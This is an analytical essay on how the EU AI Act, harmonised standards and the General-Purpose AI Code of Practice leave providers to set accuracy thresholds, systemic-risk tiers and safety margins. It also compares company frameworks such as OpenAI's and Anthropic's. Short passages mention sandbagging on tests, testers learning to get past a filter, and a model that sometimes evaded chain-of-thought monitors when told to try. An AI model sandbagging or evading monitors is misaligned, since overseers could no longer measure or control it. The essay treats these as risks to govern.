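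The EU has also set numerical limits for medical products. Pouget and Zuhdi (2024), in *AI and Product Safety Standards Under the EU AI Act*, describe the Commission's specification for tests that diagnose conditions such as HIV and SARS-CoV-2. It sets out how many experiments the manufacturer must run, whether experts or laypeople should administer the test, what to measure, and the thresholds a test must exceed. The Commission adopted these rules itself, as a "common specification", instead of leaving them to a private standards body.

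Levy and Perl propose something similar for AI. A public authority would first set an acceptable probability of failure and the conditions under which it applies. A statistical test would then calculate an upper bound on the system's failure rate, without access to the model's internals. They demonstrate the idea on an automatic braking system. Its main attraction is that it separates the value judgement from the measurement, so a company could no longer adjust the limit to suit the result. However, it doesn't help the authority choose the acceptable probability, and the test covers random disturbances but not deliberate attacks.

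The main difficulty for the CV company is that there is no agreement outside the company that 9 per cent is the right limit for wrongly rejecting qualified women. Confirming that the tool meets this limit is easier. If the tool wrongly rejected 8 per cent of about 2,800 qualified women, instead of 8 per cent of 1,000, the upper end of the plausible range would fall from 9.7 to 9 per cent. The company could collect that much data in a few months. By comparison, testing alone could hardly confirm a limit of one failure in a billion hours, because 95 per cent confidence would require about three billion hours without a failure.

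A public limit would also have to specify what to count. Pouget and Zuhdi suggest, as an example, that the Commission could require further investigation of a job evaluation system if its scores consistently differed by 20 per cent between protected groups. If an authority applied a 20 per cent threshold to the CV tool's results instead of its scores, the outcome would depend on which results it compared. The tool correctly passes 94 per cent of qualified men and 92 per cent of qualified women, a relative difference of about 2 per cent, which is far below the threshold. But it wrongly rejects 6 per cent of qualified men and 8 per cent of qualified women, so the women's rate is a third higher, which is well above the threshold.

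### Which value choices stay with the provider

Before a provider can claim the "appropriate level of accuracy" that Article 15 requires, it has to choose which metrics to use, how to balance them, how to measure them and where to set the threshold. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues argue that each of these choices looks technical but includes a judgement about which errors matter. Their example is a skin cancer app advertised as 99.8 per cent accurate. Melanoma is so rare that an app could reach a similar figure by classifying every mole as harmless.

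Some invented figures show what is at stake. Suppose that 200 of 100,000 moles are melanomas.

| | App that calls every mole harmless | App that looks for melanoma |
|---|---|---|
| Melanomas found | 0 of 200 | 180 of 200 |
| Harmless moles flagged | 0 | 5,000 |
| Accuracy (share of all answers that are correct) | 99.8% | 95.0% |
| Recall (share of melanomas found) | 0% | 90% |
| Precision (share of flagged moles that are melanomas) | Not defined | 3.5% |

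The useless app has higher accuracy because this metric counts a missed cancer and an unnecessary examination as equally bad. The provider can correct for this by giving a missed melanoma the weight of U unnecessary examinations. The useless app then has a penalty of 200U, and the other app has a penalty of 20U + 5,000. The second app is better if U is above about 28, and few people would dispute that it is.

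The choice would be much harder if a more sensitive setting found 190 melanomas but flagged 25,000 harmless moles. It would find ten more cancers but require 20,000 more examinations, so it would be the better setting only if U is above 2,000. Dermatologists can estimate how harmful a late diagnosis is and how long patients would wait if clinics had to examine 20,000 more people, but they cannot measure how many anxious people and occupied appointments would be as bad as one missed cancer. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues add that some people would reject any such exchange rate between a patient's death and the efficiency of a health system.

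Balancing the metrics raises the same problem. A provider can combine precision and recall into one number, the F-score, using a parameter that sets their relative importance. The parameter has a non-linear effect, so an outsider can't easily tell from the score how much weight the provider gave to missed cancers. Reporting precision and recall separately is more transparent, but the provider then has to set a threshold for each.

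The choice of test data can hide how a tool treats some groups. Developers often make sure that a test set contains the right proportion of each sex or age group, but this doesn't guarantee the right proportions for combinations of characteristics. The CV company's test set might have enough women and enough people with foreign degrees, but only 20 women with foreign degrees. If the tool wrongly rejected three of them, the true rate of wrongful rejection for that group could plausibly be anywhere from 3 to 38 per cent. The Act requires documentation of accuracy for relevant groups, but someone still has to decide which groups are relevant and how much uncertainty about their results is tolerable.

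Tamponi and colleagues reach a similar result for robustness, broadly a system's ability to keep performing well when conditions change. They argue that robustness means little until the provider has specified which aspect of performance should stay stable and which changes it should withstand. For the CV tool, one could test whether spelling mistakes alter an applicant's ranking. An employer hiring a copy editor may want spelling to affect the ranking, but for a warehouse job this could disadvantage dyslexic applicants for no good reason. The right test therefore depends on the job as well as the software.

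Researchers disagree about how much better standards could help. Tamponi and colleagues propose general standards for shared principles, more specific standards beneath them for particular fields, and a regularly updated collection of tests. They expect this to leave less room for arbitrary choices. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues doubt that even task-specific standards will settle the value questions, because standards bodies usually avoid such questions and scientists don't agree on which error rates are acceptable. They expect the planned standard on accuracy to focus on procedure.

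The diagnostic tests suggest that both are partly right. Detailed thresholds are possible when a product has a narrow purpose and a body with public authority is willing to set them. A standard for CV screening could prescribe a minimum sample size and require separate results for women with foreign degrees, but JTC 21 may be the wrong body to choose the maximum rate of wrong rejections.

### Whether private committees should decide

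Pouget and Zuhdi report that many people who write standards share this doubt and were reluctant to set thresholds for risks to fundamental rights, because they felt they lacked both the expertise and the authority. ANEC, which represents consumers in European standardisation, and the digital rights network EDRi argued that decisions with severe consequences for people's rights belong in the democratic process. CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* reports that ANEC has nevertheless contributed to the technical work on EN 18286 from the beginning.

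Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, took the objection further in a complaint to the Ombudsman in July 2025. It claimed that a few large companies dominated the work on AI standards and asked for the experts' affiliations and the committee's minutes to be made public. The European Commission (2025) had told the group, referring to the standards bodies, that it was "not responsible for the content they produce". When the group asked for the affiliations of JTC 21's experts, the Commission, which is supposed to supervise the process, replied that it held no documents showing them.

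The Commission's defence relies on its role at each stage and on rulings by the EU's Court of Justice. The Commission writes the request, receives a progress report every six months and reviews the finished text. Seven of its officials follow JTC 21 as non-voting observers, and in February 2025 about a dozen officials reviewed all the drafts. In *James Elliott Construction* (2016), the Court held that a harmonised standard forms part of EU law even though a private body wrote it, partly because the Commission closely monitors the process. In *Public.Resource.Org* (2024), the Court found an overriding public interest in giving people access to harmonised standards, which are normally copyrighted and sold.

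The European Ombudsman largely accepted the defence in its decision of 25 November 2026, *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability*. It found no maladministration and concluded that standards undergo meaningful review of their substance before the Commission approves them. It also suggested ways for the Commission to push the standards bodies towards greater transparency.

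These safeguards are a good answer to the charge that private bodies make law without supervision, but they are less convincing on questions of value. The Commission can reject a standard that falls short of the Act, but the Act sets no maximum error rate against which to check it. The Commission also says it has no power to interfere with a standard's technical content once the standard meets the legal requirements.

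The committee left risk levels out of prEN 18228, so each provider must decide how much risk is acceptable. This is also a difficulty for the critics, because a company deciding alone is no more democratic than a committee and has no duty to hold a public enquiry on the limit it sets.

Pouget and Zuhdi recommend that the Commission consider guidelines or common specifications for risks to fundamental rights and work with civil society on the thresholds. Article 41 of the Act allows the Commission to adopt common specifications if, among other conditions, harmonised standards do not sufficiently address fundamental rights. It would have to set thresholds separately for each use, because a disparity that only calls for further investigation in recruitment could be far too large in a system that controls access to medical care.

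## How a model provider sets its own criteria for acceptable systemic risk

Article 9 gives the provider of a high-risk system wide discretion but requires the remaining risk to be acceptable. Article 55, which covers general-purpose models with systemic risk, has no such requirement. Its first paragraph, available on the Future of Life Institute's *Article 55* page, requires the provider to evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model do harm. The provider must also "assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at Union level".

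Article 55 requires a provider to mitigate systemic risk but does not specify by how much. To mitigate a risk only means to make it smaller, so on a literal reading, a company that lowered the yearly chance of a catastrophe from 10 per cent to 9 would comply. The Act's stated aim of a high level of protection for health and safety makes that reading implausible, but it does not settle how much more the company must do. Christoph Winter, general editor of a legal commentary on these rules, says in the Institute for Law & AI's *Announcing the Cambridge Commentary on EU General-Purpose AI Law* (2026) that many of the most important provisions "admit of more than one reasonable interpretation".

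The Safety and Security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, commits each signatory to keeping the systemic risks of its models "acceptable". Each company decides what "acceptable" means for its own models and must write down how it determines whether the risks meet that standard. According to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025), 13 independent experts wrote the Code with input from over 1,000 stakeholders, including model providers, academics and civil society groups.

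### From a list of risks to an estimate

Under Commitment 1, a signatory writes a Safety and Security Framework, which sets out its criteria and procedures. Before putting a model on the market, it identifies the systemic risks, analyses them and decides whether they are acceptable. If they are not, it adds safeguards and repeats the process. It also runs lighter tests throughout the model's life at points it chooses, such as after a certain amount of training.

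Commitment 2 covers identification. Every signatory must include four risks:

- attacks or accidents involving chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear materials, for instance because a model makes it much easier for a malicious person to build a weapon
- loss of control, meaning that people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down the model
- large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks, including attacks on critical infrastructure
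- harmful manipulation, which means using persuasion or deception to distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or important decision-makers

The provider must also look for other risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The Code's examples range from discrimination and loss of privacy to the concentration of power. The provider has to judge whether each of these risks meets the Act's definition of systemic risk, so the strict reading discussed by Kutterer matters. Under that reading, a provider could argue that its model discriminates no more than smaller models do, so discrimination is not "specific" to its high-impact capabilities and can be left out. It cannot use this argument for the four listed risks. For every risk it identifies, the provider also develops scenarios of how the harm could happen.

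Under Commitment 3, the provider gathers evidence on each risk from sources such as the literature, incident databases and tests of the model. Some of the testing must be open-ended, because a fixed set of questions can miss abilities that nobody expected. The testers must also try hard to bring out everything the model can do (elicitation), matching the skill of the attackers in the scenario and guarding against sandbagging, where a model deliberately does badly on a test.

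These methods must normally be state of the art, which the Code defines as the forefront of research, governance and technology, "beyond best practice". A signatory therefore can't defend a weak test by saying that competitors use it too. It may use a less advanced method only if that method conclusively rules out the risk. The draft risk management standard for high-risk systems has a less demanding definition of "state of the art".

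Finally, the provider estimates the probability and severity of the harm. It can do this in numbers, for example as a range of probabilities and a range of damage in euros, but a verbal score such as "moderate" or "critical" is also enough. Verbal scores are easier to produce when there is little data, but they are harder to prove wrong, and two companies may give the same risk different scores.

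### What Measure 4.1 requires

Under Commitment 4, a signatory decides whether its model's systemic risks are acceptable. For each identified risk, Measure 4.1 requires it to define systemic risk tiers against which it can compare the model. The tiers must be measurable and based on the model's capabilities, but they may also include other measures, such as risk estimates or the model's propensities (what it tends to do). At least one tier must be one that the model has not yet reached. If tiers don't suit a risk, the signatory may use other criteria, except for the four listed risks.

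The signatory must then describe in its Framework how it will use the tiers to decide whether each risk, and the overall systemic risk, is acceptable, and justify why using them this way ensures that the risks are acceptable. The Framework also includes a general description of the safeguards each tier would require and an estimate of when the company will have a model that exceeds the highest tier reached so far.

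Reaching a tier need not prevent a release, since a company can decide that a model below the tier may go to everyone and that a model above it needs stronger safeguards. The tier that the model has not reached serves as an advance warning, because the company has to describe the next level of danger before it has a finished product at that level. Once a model reaches the highest tier, the company has to define a new one above it. Measure 4.1 does not require the company to set a tier at which it would abandon the model.

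Tiers are based mainly on a model's abilities, which are only one part of risk. The damage from a model that is good at hacking also depends on how many criminals use it and how well their targets defend themselves. Signatories must take their estimates of probability and severity into account, but they don't have to express the limit on acceptable risk in those terms. A company could estimate a 1 per cent yearly chance of a billion-euro cyberattack and still base its decision mainly on a hacking test. The advantage is that hacking ability is much easier to measure than the probability of an attack that has never happened.

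The duty to justify the tiers limits where a company can place them, but only vaguely, because the Code does not specify what kind of justification is good enough. The company has to appeal to something beyond its own criteria. If "acceptable" simply meant "below the company's own tier", any tier would pass and the justification would be pointless. The company might argue that attackers can already get equally good help elsewhere, or that the expected damage is small compared with that of existing cybercrime.

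It also has no method for combining the risks into an overall risk. A model might be just below the tiers for both cyberattacks and loss of control. The combined risk could be greater than either result indicates, because a model that is good at breaking into computers has more ways to evade the people who run it.

A company can also change its tiers. Article 9 requires providers of high-risk systems to set their thresholds before testing. The Code instead sets deadlines for the Framework, which a signatory must complete within four weeks of notifying the Commission of the model and at least two weeks before putting the model on the market. The signatory can update the Framework later if it records how and why. The Code does not expressly forbid a company from raising a tier after a disappointing test, but the company would have to justify the new tier.

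### The safety margin

When applying its criteria, a signatory must include a safety margin that is "appropriate for the systemic risk". The margin has to take into account limitations, changes and uncertainties in three areas:

- **The source of the risk.** The model may become more capable after the assessment, for instance because the company gives it better tools.
- **The assessment.** Testers may have failed to bring out the model's full ability, or similar assessments may have been inaccurate in the past.
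- **The safeguards.** Users may find ways around them, or someone may switch them off.

The Code does not set a size for the margin. But one of its recitals stresses the precautionary principle where scientific data are too poor for a complete assessment, which suggests that a company should use a wider margin when it knows less.

### An invented example of a cyberattack tier

Suppose an AI company sets a tier for cyberattacks (the figures here are invented). A model reaches the tier if it breaks into a simulated company network without human help in at least 50 per cent of attempts. Below the tier, the company may offer the model to everyone with its ordinary safeguards. At or above it, the company must either use a filter that blocks at least 95 per cent of requests for help with attacks or restrict the model to customers it has vetted.

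The company's new model succeeded in 410 of 1,000 attempts, or 41 per cent. But the testers had only four weeks, and criminals may spend months building better tools around the model. The company's three previous models give an idea of how much such tools could raise the success rate.

| Earlier model | Score before release | Best score outsiders later achieved | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12% | 17% | 5 points |
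| B | 20% | 27% | 7 points |
| C | 31% | 43% | 12 points |

The decision on the new model depends on how the company turns these results into an allowance for ability that its tests missed.

| Allowance | Adjusted score | Tier of 50% | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41% | Not reached | Release to everyone |
| Average past increase (8 points) | 49% | Not reached | Release to everyone |
| Largest past increase (12 points) | 53% | Reached | Strong filter or vetted customers only |
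| Smallest past increase as a share of the original score (35%) | 55% | Reached | Strong filter or vetted customers only |

The Code requires some allowance, because the margin must take under-tested ability into account. An allowance of 8 points would have been too small for model C, and the increases have grown as the models have improved. It also leaves no room for later gains in capability, or for chance, which could account for about 3 points in a test of this size. A critic would have a good case that 8 points is not "appropriate", but the Code has no formula to settle the question.

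Suppose the company allows a margin of 12 points and adds a filter. In the first test, the filter blocks 97 per cent of requests for help with attacks, above the required 95. But after two weeks of practice, the testers have learned to disguise their requests, and the filter blocks only 88 per cent. Since the margin also has to cover failing safeguards, the company offers the model only to vetted security firms and will repeat the assessment before any wider release.

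If the company had set the tier at 60 per cent instead of 50, all four calculations would have led to a release to everyone. The company also chose the simulated network, and a 50 per cent success rate against a badly protected small firm means much less than the same rate against a bank. The margin makes the company more careful in comparing the model with the tier, but it doesn't correct a tier that is too high.

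### Going ahead, restricting or stopping

Under Measure 4.2, a signatory may proceed with a model only if it has determined that the model's systemic risks are acceptable. The rule covers developing and using the model as well as selling it, so it can apply to a model that the company is still training or using for its own research. It is less clear how far the Act itself applies before a model goes on the market. The law firm Orrick compared the draft and final versions of the Commission's July 2025 guidelines on model providers' duties. Its *EU Commission* (2025) reports that the Commission had announced an explanation of this point, but that the final guidelines contain no significant one.

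If the risks are not acceptable, or the company can foresee that they soon won't be, it must hold back, restrict, withdraw or recall the model as necessary, add safeguards, and repeat the identification, analysis and acceptance decision before going any further. If no safeguard is good enough, the company cannot proceed. Schuett reached the same conclusion about high-risk systems under Article 9.

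The company's own finding triggers this rule. In the example, the company must restrict its model if it uses a margin of 12 points, but not if it uses 8. Measure 4.2 stops a company from overriding its safety assessment for commercial reasons, as long as those reasons did not already influence the tier or the margin.

### Models that are no riskier than an earlier one

The Code reduces the work for a "similarly safe or safer model", which poses no materially greater systemic risk than an earlier "safe reference model". The company must not foresee any materially different way the new model could cause the harm. The new model must also score no higher on relevant benchmarks, apart from negligible differences and minor gains that do not materially increase the risk. There must be no other reasonable grounds to believe the risk is materially greater. The company also needs detailed knowledge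 of the reference model, which it has if it developed that model itself.

A signatory may skip outside evaluations of a risk for which its model qualifies. If the model qualifies for every identified risk, the signatory also doesn't need to update its report to the AI Office every six months. It must still decide whether the risks are acceptable. The rule makes sense for a smaller, cheaper version of an existing model, since repeating all the tests would probably reveal little.

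The Code of Practice sets looser conditions for reference models that were already on the market when it was published on 10 July 2025. Such a model can serve as a reference even if its provider never assessed it under the Code, but there must be no reasonable grounds to believe that its risks are unacceptable. This is a weaker condition than a finding that the risks are acceptable, so a provider can justify a new model by comparing it with an old one whose risks it may never have formally accepted.

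Small increases in capability could also add up if each new model becomes the reference for the next, so that the tenth is much more capable than the first. The Code does not expressly forbid this, though a company that noticed the trend would have reasonable grounds to doubt the comparison. If a model loses its status as a reference, the company has six months to find another or do the work it skipped.

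### What the provider may choose

The Code regulates how a provider makes the decision much more closely than it regulates the level of risk.

| Left to the provider | Fixed by the Code |
|---|---|
| Which further risks it considers systemic | The four risks that every signatory must cover |
| How many tiers there are and where they lie | For the four risks, tiers that are measurable and based on capability, with at least one not yet reached |
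| How cautious the safety margin is | A margin that covers capability gains, errors in assessment and failing safeguards |
| Whether estimates are numerical or verbal | An estimate of both probability and severity, using state-of-the-art methods |
| Which argument justifies the criteria | A written justification in the Framework |
| Which safeguards it uses | No proceeding while the provider finds the risks unacceptable |

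Companies are not entirely free in making the choices on the left, because tiers, margins and safeguards must all be "appropriate", which the glossary defines as suitable and necessary for assessing or mitigating systemic risk. If a company set its cyberattack tier so high that only a model able to shut down a continent's power supply would reach it, the tier would not be appropriate, however long the justification. But most disputes will be more like the one between 50 and 60 per cent, where the word "appropriate" gives little guidance.

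### The legal effect of signing

Law firms disagree about what a company gains by signing the Code. RPC tells clients in *Navigating the AI Act* (2025) that signatories that follow the Code "will be deemed to comply" with the Act's duties for general-purpose models. A law firm writing on Mondaq, a site that republishes legal commentary, expects them to have a "presumption of compliance". But Crowell & Moring warns in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Published* that the Code "does not provide legal certainty".

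The Act supports Crowell & Moring's reading. Article 55(2) allows providers to rely on a code "to demonstrate compliance". Its next sentence grants the presumption of conformity to providers that comply with harmonised standards, and does not mention codes. Recital 117, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 56 Codes of Practice*, makes the same distinction. Samwald and colleagues also write in the Code's objectives that adherence "does not constitute conclusive evidence of compliance".

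Following the Code is therefore evidence that a provider has met its duties, but it does not create a presumption of compliance. The Commission could conclude, without first rebutting a presumption, that the invented company's 50 per cent tier was too high to satisfy Article 55, even if the company had followed every measure in the Code.

Part of the confusion may come from the Commission's assessment of the Code. CADE's *EU Commission endorses General-Purpose AI Code of Practice as tool for compliance* reports that the Commission found, in an official opinion of 1 August 2025, that the Code "adequately covers" Articles 53 and 55. Article 56, which provides for the assessment, does not give signatories a presumption of conformity on the basis of such a finding, although *The AI Act's GPAI Code*, written earlier that year, had argued that they would have one. The Commission assessed whether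 the Code deals with the right duties, and it could not have approved tiers that companies had yet to write.

The Code can also differ from the Act. The European Ombudsman's *Ombudswoman asks Commission for clarity on guidelines assisting AI Act implementation* describes a complaint by a Member of the European Parliament about possible discrepancies between the two on information about energy consumption. Where they differ, the Act prevails, because a voluntary code cannot change a regulation.

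Signing the Code still has practical advantages. According to Orrick, the Commission says in its guidelines that it will focus on whether signatories adhere to the Code, and that adherence may reduce a fine. The AI Office would therefore probably check first whether the invented company had applied its tier and margin as promised, and only then, if at all, whether 50 per cent was the right tier.

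### The Code as co-regulation

*The AI Act's GPAI Code* places the Code in a longer history of co-regulation, in which companies help work out the details of their duties and a public authority supervises the result. EU policymakers were at first sceptical of this approach but tried it with codes on illegal hate speech in 2016 and disinformation in 2018. The article describes the codes of conduct under the EU's data protection law as the closest precedent, because they too help companies demonstrate compliance with binding rules.

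The main concern in the article is that signing could put a company at a disadvantage. If authorities focused on companies that broke their commitments, a company might attract less attention by making none. The Commission's guidelines partly address this by announcing more information requests for companies that do not sign.

A more powerful remedy is for the Commission to give a code "general validity" through an implementing act. The Act does not define the term. On the broader reading in the article, the Code would then bind every provider, much as the German state can extend a collective wage agreement to a whole industry. On a narrower reading, the Code would be valid throughout the EU, but only for those who use it. Even the broader reading would change little about the level of acceptable risk, because every provider would have to write and justify tiers but could still choose its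 own.

### What a provider that does not sign must show

Article 55(1) also applies to non-signatories. Under Article 55(2), they must demonstrate "alternative adequate means of compliance", which the Commission then assesses. The chairs and vice-chairs who drafted the Safety and Security chapter describe it, in a statement on a Future of Life Institute website, as "a way of complying" with part of the Act's duties, so other ways are possible. A company could, for example, set a limit on expected damage in euros instead of using capability tiers. But it would have to show that its whole method satisfied Article 55, and it could not cite an official opinion that the method covers the right duties.

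On its *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* page, the European Commission says it expects non-signatories to report how they intend to comply, but notes that the guidelines are not legally binding. Orrick points out that the guidelines give no legal basis for requiring this information unless the AI Office has requested it. A company could therefore decline to volunteer a report, but it would still need to be ready to answer a formal request.

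Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the AI Office sent these requests on 24 August 2026, with additional questions on Article 55 for providers of models with systemic risk. Mätzler, whose firm represents model providers, infers that the AI Office expects companies to have signed the Code or to be complying with its three chapters in another way. The legal duty is to comply with the Act, not the chapters. But the research centre CSET called the Safety and Security chapter the clearest account so far of how the EU expects frontier developers to test and secure their models, so officials will probably compare any alternative with it.

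### Room for a later standard

Providers can rely on the Code under Article 55(2) only "until a harmonised standard is published". As of December 2026, no such standard exists for systemic risk. Once one exists and the AI Office considers it suitable, providers that follow it will be presumed to comply with the duties it covers. *The AI Act's GPAI Code* suggests that a regularly updated code might work better than a standard.

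Companies could still choose their own tiers under a standard for models if it left the acceptable level of risk open, as the draft for high-risk systems does. The invented company could then keep its 50 per cent tier and would have a stronger legal defence than the Code gives it now.

The Commission could also set the limits itself. If the AI Office finds the Code inadequate, Article 56(9) allows the Commission to adopt common rules for carrying out the duties in Article 55, and these could in principle include tiers that apply to every provider. The August 2025 opinion makes this unlikely for now, though the Commission can reassess the Code and expects the AI Office to coordinate updates at least every two years.

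## What providers' criteria say and how they have been applied

AI companies were writing criteria for acceptable risk well before the Code existed. Anthropic issued the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. Such a policy links the safeguards a company must have in place to what its models can do. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, helped develop the idea. According to *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a forum post by someone who worked on the idea with METR, one aim was to create urgency, because a company that has promised not to train a very capable model without certain safeguards has a strong reason to get them ready in time.

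OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework in December 2023, and other developers later published similar policies. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists features that these policies share, including conditions for halting development and a commitment not to underestimate a model's abilities in tests. It also notes that each policy has its own approach to managing risk.

OpenAI has both a Preparedness Framework and, since 28 May 2026, a *Frontier Governance Framework*. The newer document is the public summary of the Framework that the Code requires, and it also serves as the company's framework under a Californian law. When OpenAI released it, the company said that the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its own approach (OpenAI, 2026).

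### Four companies' thresholds for cyberattacks

The four companies below all signed the Code's Safety and Security chapter, and xAI signed only that chapter. OpenAI's entry comes from its 2026 framework, and the other three come from the Future of Life Institute's summary of company policies in 2025.

| Company and document | Threshold for cyberattacks | How the company measures it | What follows |
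|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework (May 2026) | Highest tier: the model finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or devises and carries out new attacks when given only a goal | Test scores chosen in advance, then expert tests and an overall judgement | No release unless safeguards bring the risk down to an acceptable level |
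| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework 3.0 (September 2025) | A level of help to attackers, described in words | Against the description, with no numerical limit | A plan for safeguards, or no release until the company has dealt with the risk |
| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy 2.2 (May 2025) | None, only thresholds for weapons of mass destruction and for AI that does AI research | Not applicable | Not applicable |
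| xAI, Risk Management Framework (August 2025) | None, only limits for biology and chemistry questions and for dishonesty | Not applicable | Not applicable |

Anthropic has issued five new versions of its policy since the version in the table. The Code requires every signatory to have tiers for cyberattacks in the Framework it gives the AI Office, whatever the signatory's own policy contains.

OpenAI has two tiers below the one in the table. In Tier 1, the model helps no more than public sources do, or gives material help with attacks that use known methods. In Tier 2, it removes an obstacle that keeps small groups from attacking on a larger scale, for instance by automating whole attacks on "reasonably hardened" targets. The tiers form a clear progression, but their boundaries depend on words such as "reasonably", "substantial" and "many". OpenAI chooses threshold scores for its automated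 tests in advance, but the public framework does not give them. A low score can help rule out that a model has reached a tier, but a high score does not prove that it has. Experts then test the model further, and the company makes a "holistic judgment" on all the evidence.

These thresholds cannot be usefully compared. In the invented example, a company's model broke into a simulated network in 41 per cent of attempts, and the threshold for the tier was 50 per cent. Placing that model in OpenAI's tiers or Google's levels would require judging how well protected the simulated network was and how much a 41 per cent success rate would help an attacker, so two careful companies could test the same model and reach different tiers.

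Only xAI had numerical limits. Its models had to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry, and to be dishonest in fewer than half of the cases in MASK, a public test of honesty. An outsider can check such limits much more easily than OpenAI's tiers, but they are useful only if they measure something closely related to the danger. The honesty limit was supposed to address loss of control, yet a model that lied in 49 per cent of the cases would have met it. The Future of Life Institute also found that xAI had not connected either limit to a scenario of how harm could happen or to particular safeguards.

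Meta, which did not sign the Code, had stated the consequences most plainly in its July 2025 framework. It would not release a model that gave significant help towards a catastrophic attack, and it would stop developing a model that could "uniquely" enable one. The word "uniquely" could weaken the second rule, because Meta could argue that the rule did not apply if a rival's model already offered the same help, even though the attack would be just as harmful.

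### No published probability of harm

None of these documents states what probability of harm the company would accept. A company could set the limit at, for example, a 1 in 10,000 chance per year that its model contributes to a cyberattack causing more than a billion dollars of damage.

OpenAI comes closest, because its framework puts figures on severity. Severe harms include a single incident with more than 50 deaths or a billion dollars of damage. The company also says it estimates the probability and severity of harm from cyberattacks, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but it publishes neither the estimates nor a limit on them. A reader therefore knows roughly which events OpenAI wants to prevent, but not whether it would release a model with a 1 per cent chance of causing one.

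The safety margin has no figure either. In OpenAI's example, the company has treated models as having crossed a threshold when it could not rule this out, even without direct evidence. This is a sensible rule for a cautious company, because missing evidence then counts against release. But the size of the margin depends on how much evidence the company needs to rule out that a model has crossed the threshold.

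Harmful manipulation is a weak point in OpenAI's framework. The Code requires tiers for this risk, but OpenAI's public summary has no table of tiers for it and calls the approach "exploratory". OpenAI argues that monitoring after release works better against influence campaigns than testing beforehand. That may be true, but the argument concerns safeguards and doesn't provide a criterion for accepting the risk. The full Framework that OpenAI gives the AI Office may include such a criterion.

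The tiers for loss of control are exploratory too, apart from those for models that improve themselves. A model reaches Tier 2 when its work is broadly equal to a human expert's and it can "reliably" evade detection, including by monitors that read its chain of thought (the reasoning it writes out before it acts). In September 2026, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reported that the company's new model, GPT-6 Astra, could sometimes evade its internal monitors when testers told it to try. That presumably falls short of "reliably", but the framework does not say what success rate would count as reliable.

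### Two comparisons from 2025

Stelling, Yang and colleagues compared company policies with the Code before most of these documents existed in their present form. Their study from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice*, collects company quotations that match the Code's safety and security measures. It lists separately the measures for which they found fewer than three relevant quotations.

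This method is good at finding practices that companies have never mentioned in public. It is less useful for judging the quality of a criterion, because a lax cyberattack threshold can be quoted as easily as a strict one. A company may also follow practices it hasn't written about, or not follow those it has.

The Future of Life Institute reviewed eight developers' policies measure by measure. It found no public safety framework at three, the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud. The other five had thresholds, but Anthropic and OpenAI had not explained how they chose theirs. Anthropic wrote in its policy that it was "uncertain how to choose a specific threshold" for weapons risks. The two companies also had not clearly connected their thresholds to particular tests, so an outsider couldn't tell which result would trigger which safeguard.

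The same comparison covers who decides at each company. At Anthropic, the chief executive and an officer responsible for the policy made the decision, which then went to the board and a trust that helps oversee the company. At OpenAI, the company's leaders could reject the recommendation of a Safety Advisory Group, and a board committee could reverse the leaders' decision. Google DeepMind used internal councils. Meta left the final decision to a leadership team whose members it did not identify. The Future of Life Institute found no clear account of how xAI decided, but noted xAI's argument that the expected benefits of a release may outweigh the risks revealed by a test.

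OpenAI and Anthropic have changed their policies a good deal since then. OpenAI has published tiers for loss of control and says that it now chooses test scores in advance. As a signatory, it also has to justify its decisions in a Model Report, whereas in 2025 the Future of Life Institute found no written duty to tell any outside body when a model was too dangerous. The main gap the institute found in OpenAI's policy has only partly closed, because the public framework does not include the chosen scores. Anthropic has introduced regular Risk Reports with rules for outside review.

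It has also become less clear who at OpenAI prepares the assessments. According to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026), the *Financial Times* reported in August that the company had disbanded the team responsible for assessing catastrophic risks. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains.

### How Anthropic rewrote its commitment

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* allowed the company to release a model only if the model's abilities were far enough below the policy's thresholds, or if they had passed a threshold and Anthropic had put the required stronger safeguards in place.

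Version 3.0 replaced this policy on 24 February 2026. Anthropic (2026) explained that it wanted to keep the parts that had worked, improve the rest, and make its decisions more transparent and accountable. AiNews' *Anthropic revises AI safety policy with risk reports* adds that the company had reassessed how well the assumptions behind the original policy had held up. That policy acknowledged that one company might never manage some safeguards alone, particularly those against hackers working for a state, and Anthropic had assumed that governments would help as models became more capable.

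The current version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), 3.4, took effect on 8 July. It begins with recommendations for the whole industry, then sets out the company's own safety roadmap and its Risk Reports. An appendix covers commitments that relate to competitors. OpenAI made a similar allowance in April 2025, when, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*, it reserved the right to adjust its requirements if a rival released a dangerous model without comparable safeguards. The level of risk a company accepts can therefore depend on what its competitors accept.

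The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objects that the change broke promises that many people had relied on when making important decisions. He describes flexibility as the new policy's basic design principle and expects the policy's exact wording to matter less than usual. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, from the AI governance research centre GovAI, is more favourable. It says it is better for a company to be honest about what it can do than to make commitments it would not keep. It also welcomes the new reports, although they still rely largely on what Anthropic says about itself, and raises the concern that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own policies.

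GovAI gives a good reason for changing a promise the company could not keep, but doesn't answer Mowshowitz's complaint. The old rule was valuable because it was supposed to hold even when it became inconvenient. If a company can replace such a rule once it expects to break it, outsiders should treat the rule as a statement of the company's current intentions. The Code lets signatories revise their Frameworks, so it wouldn't have prevented the change.

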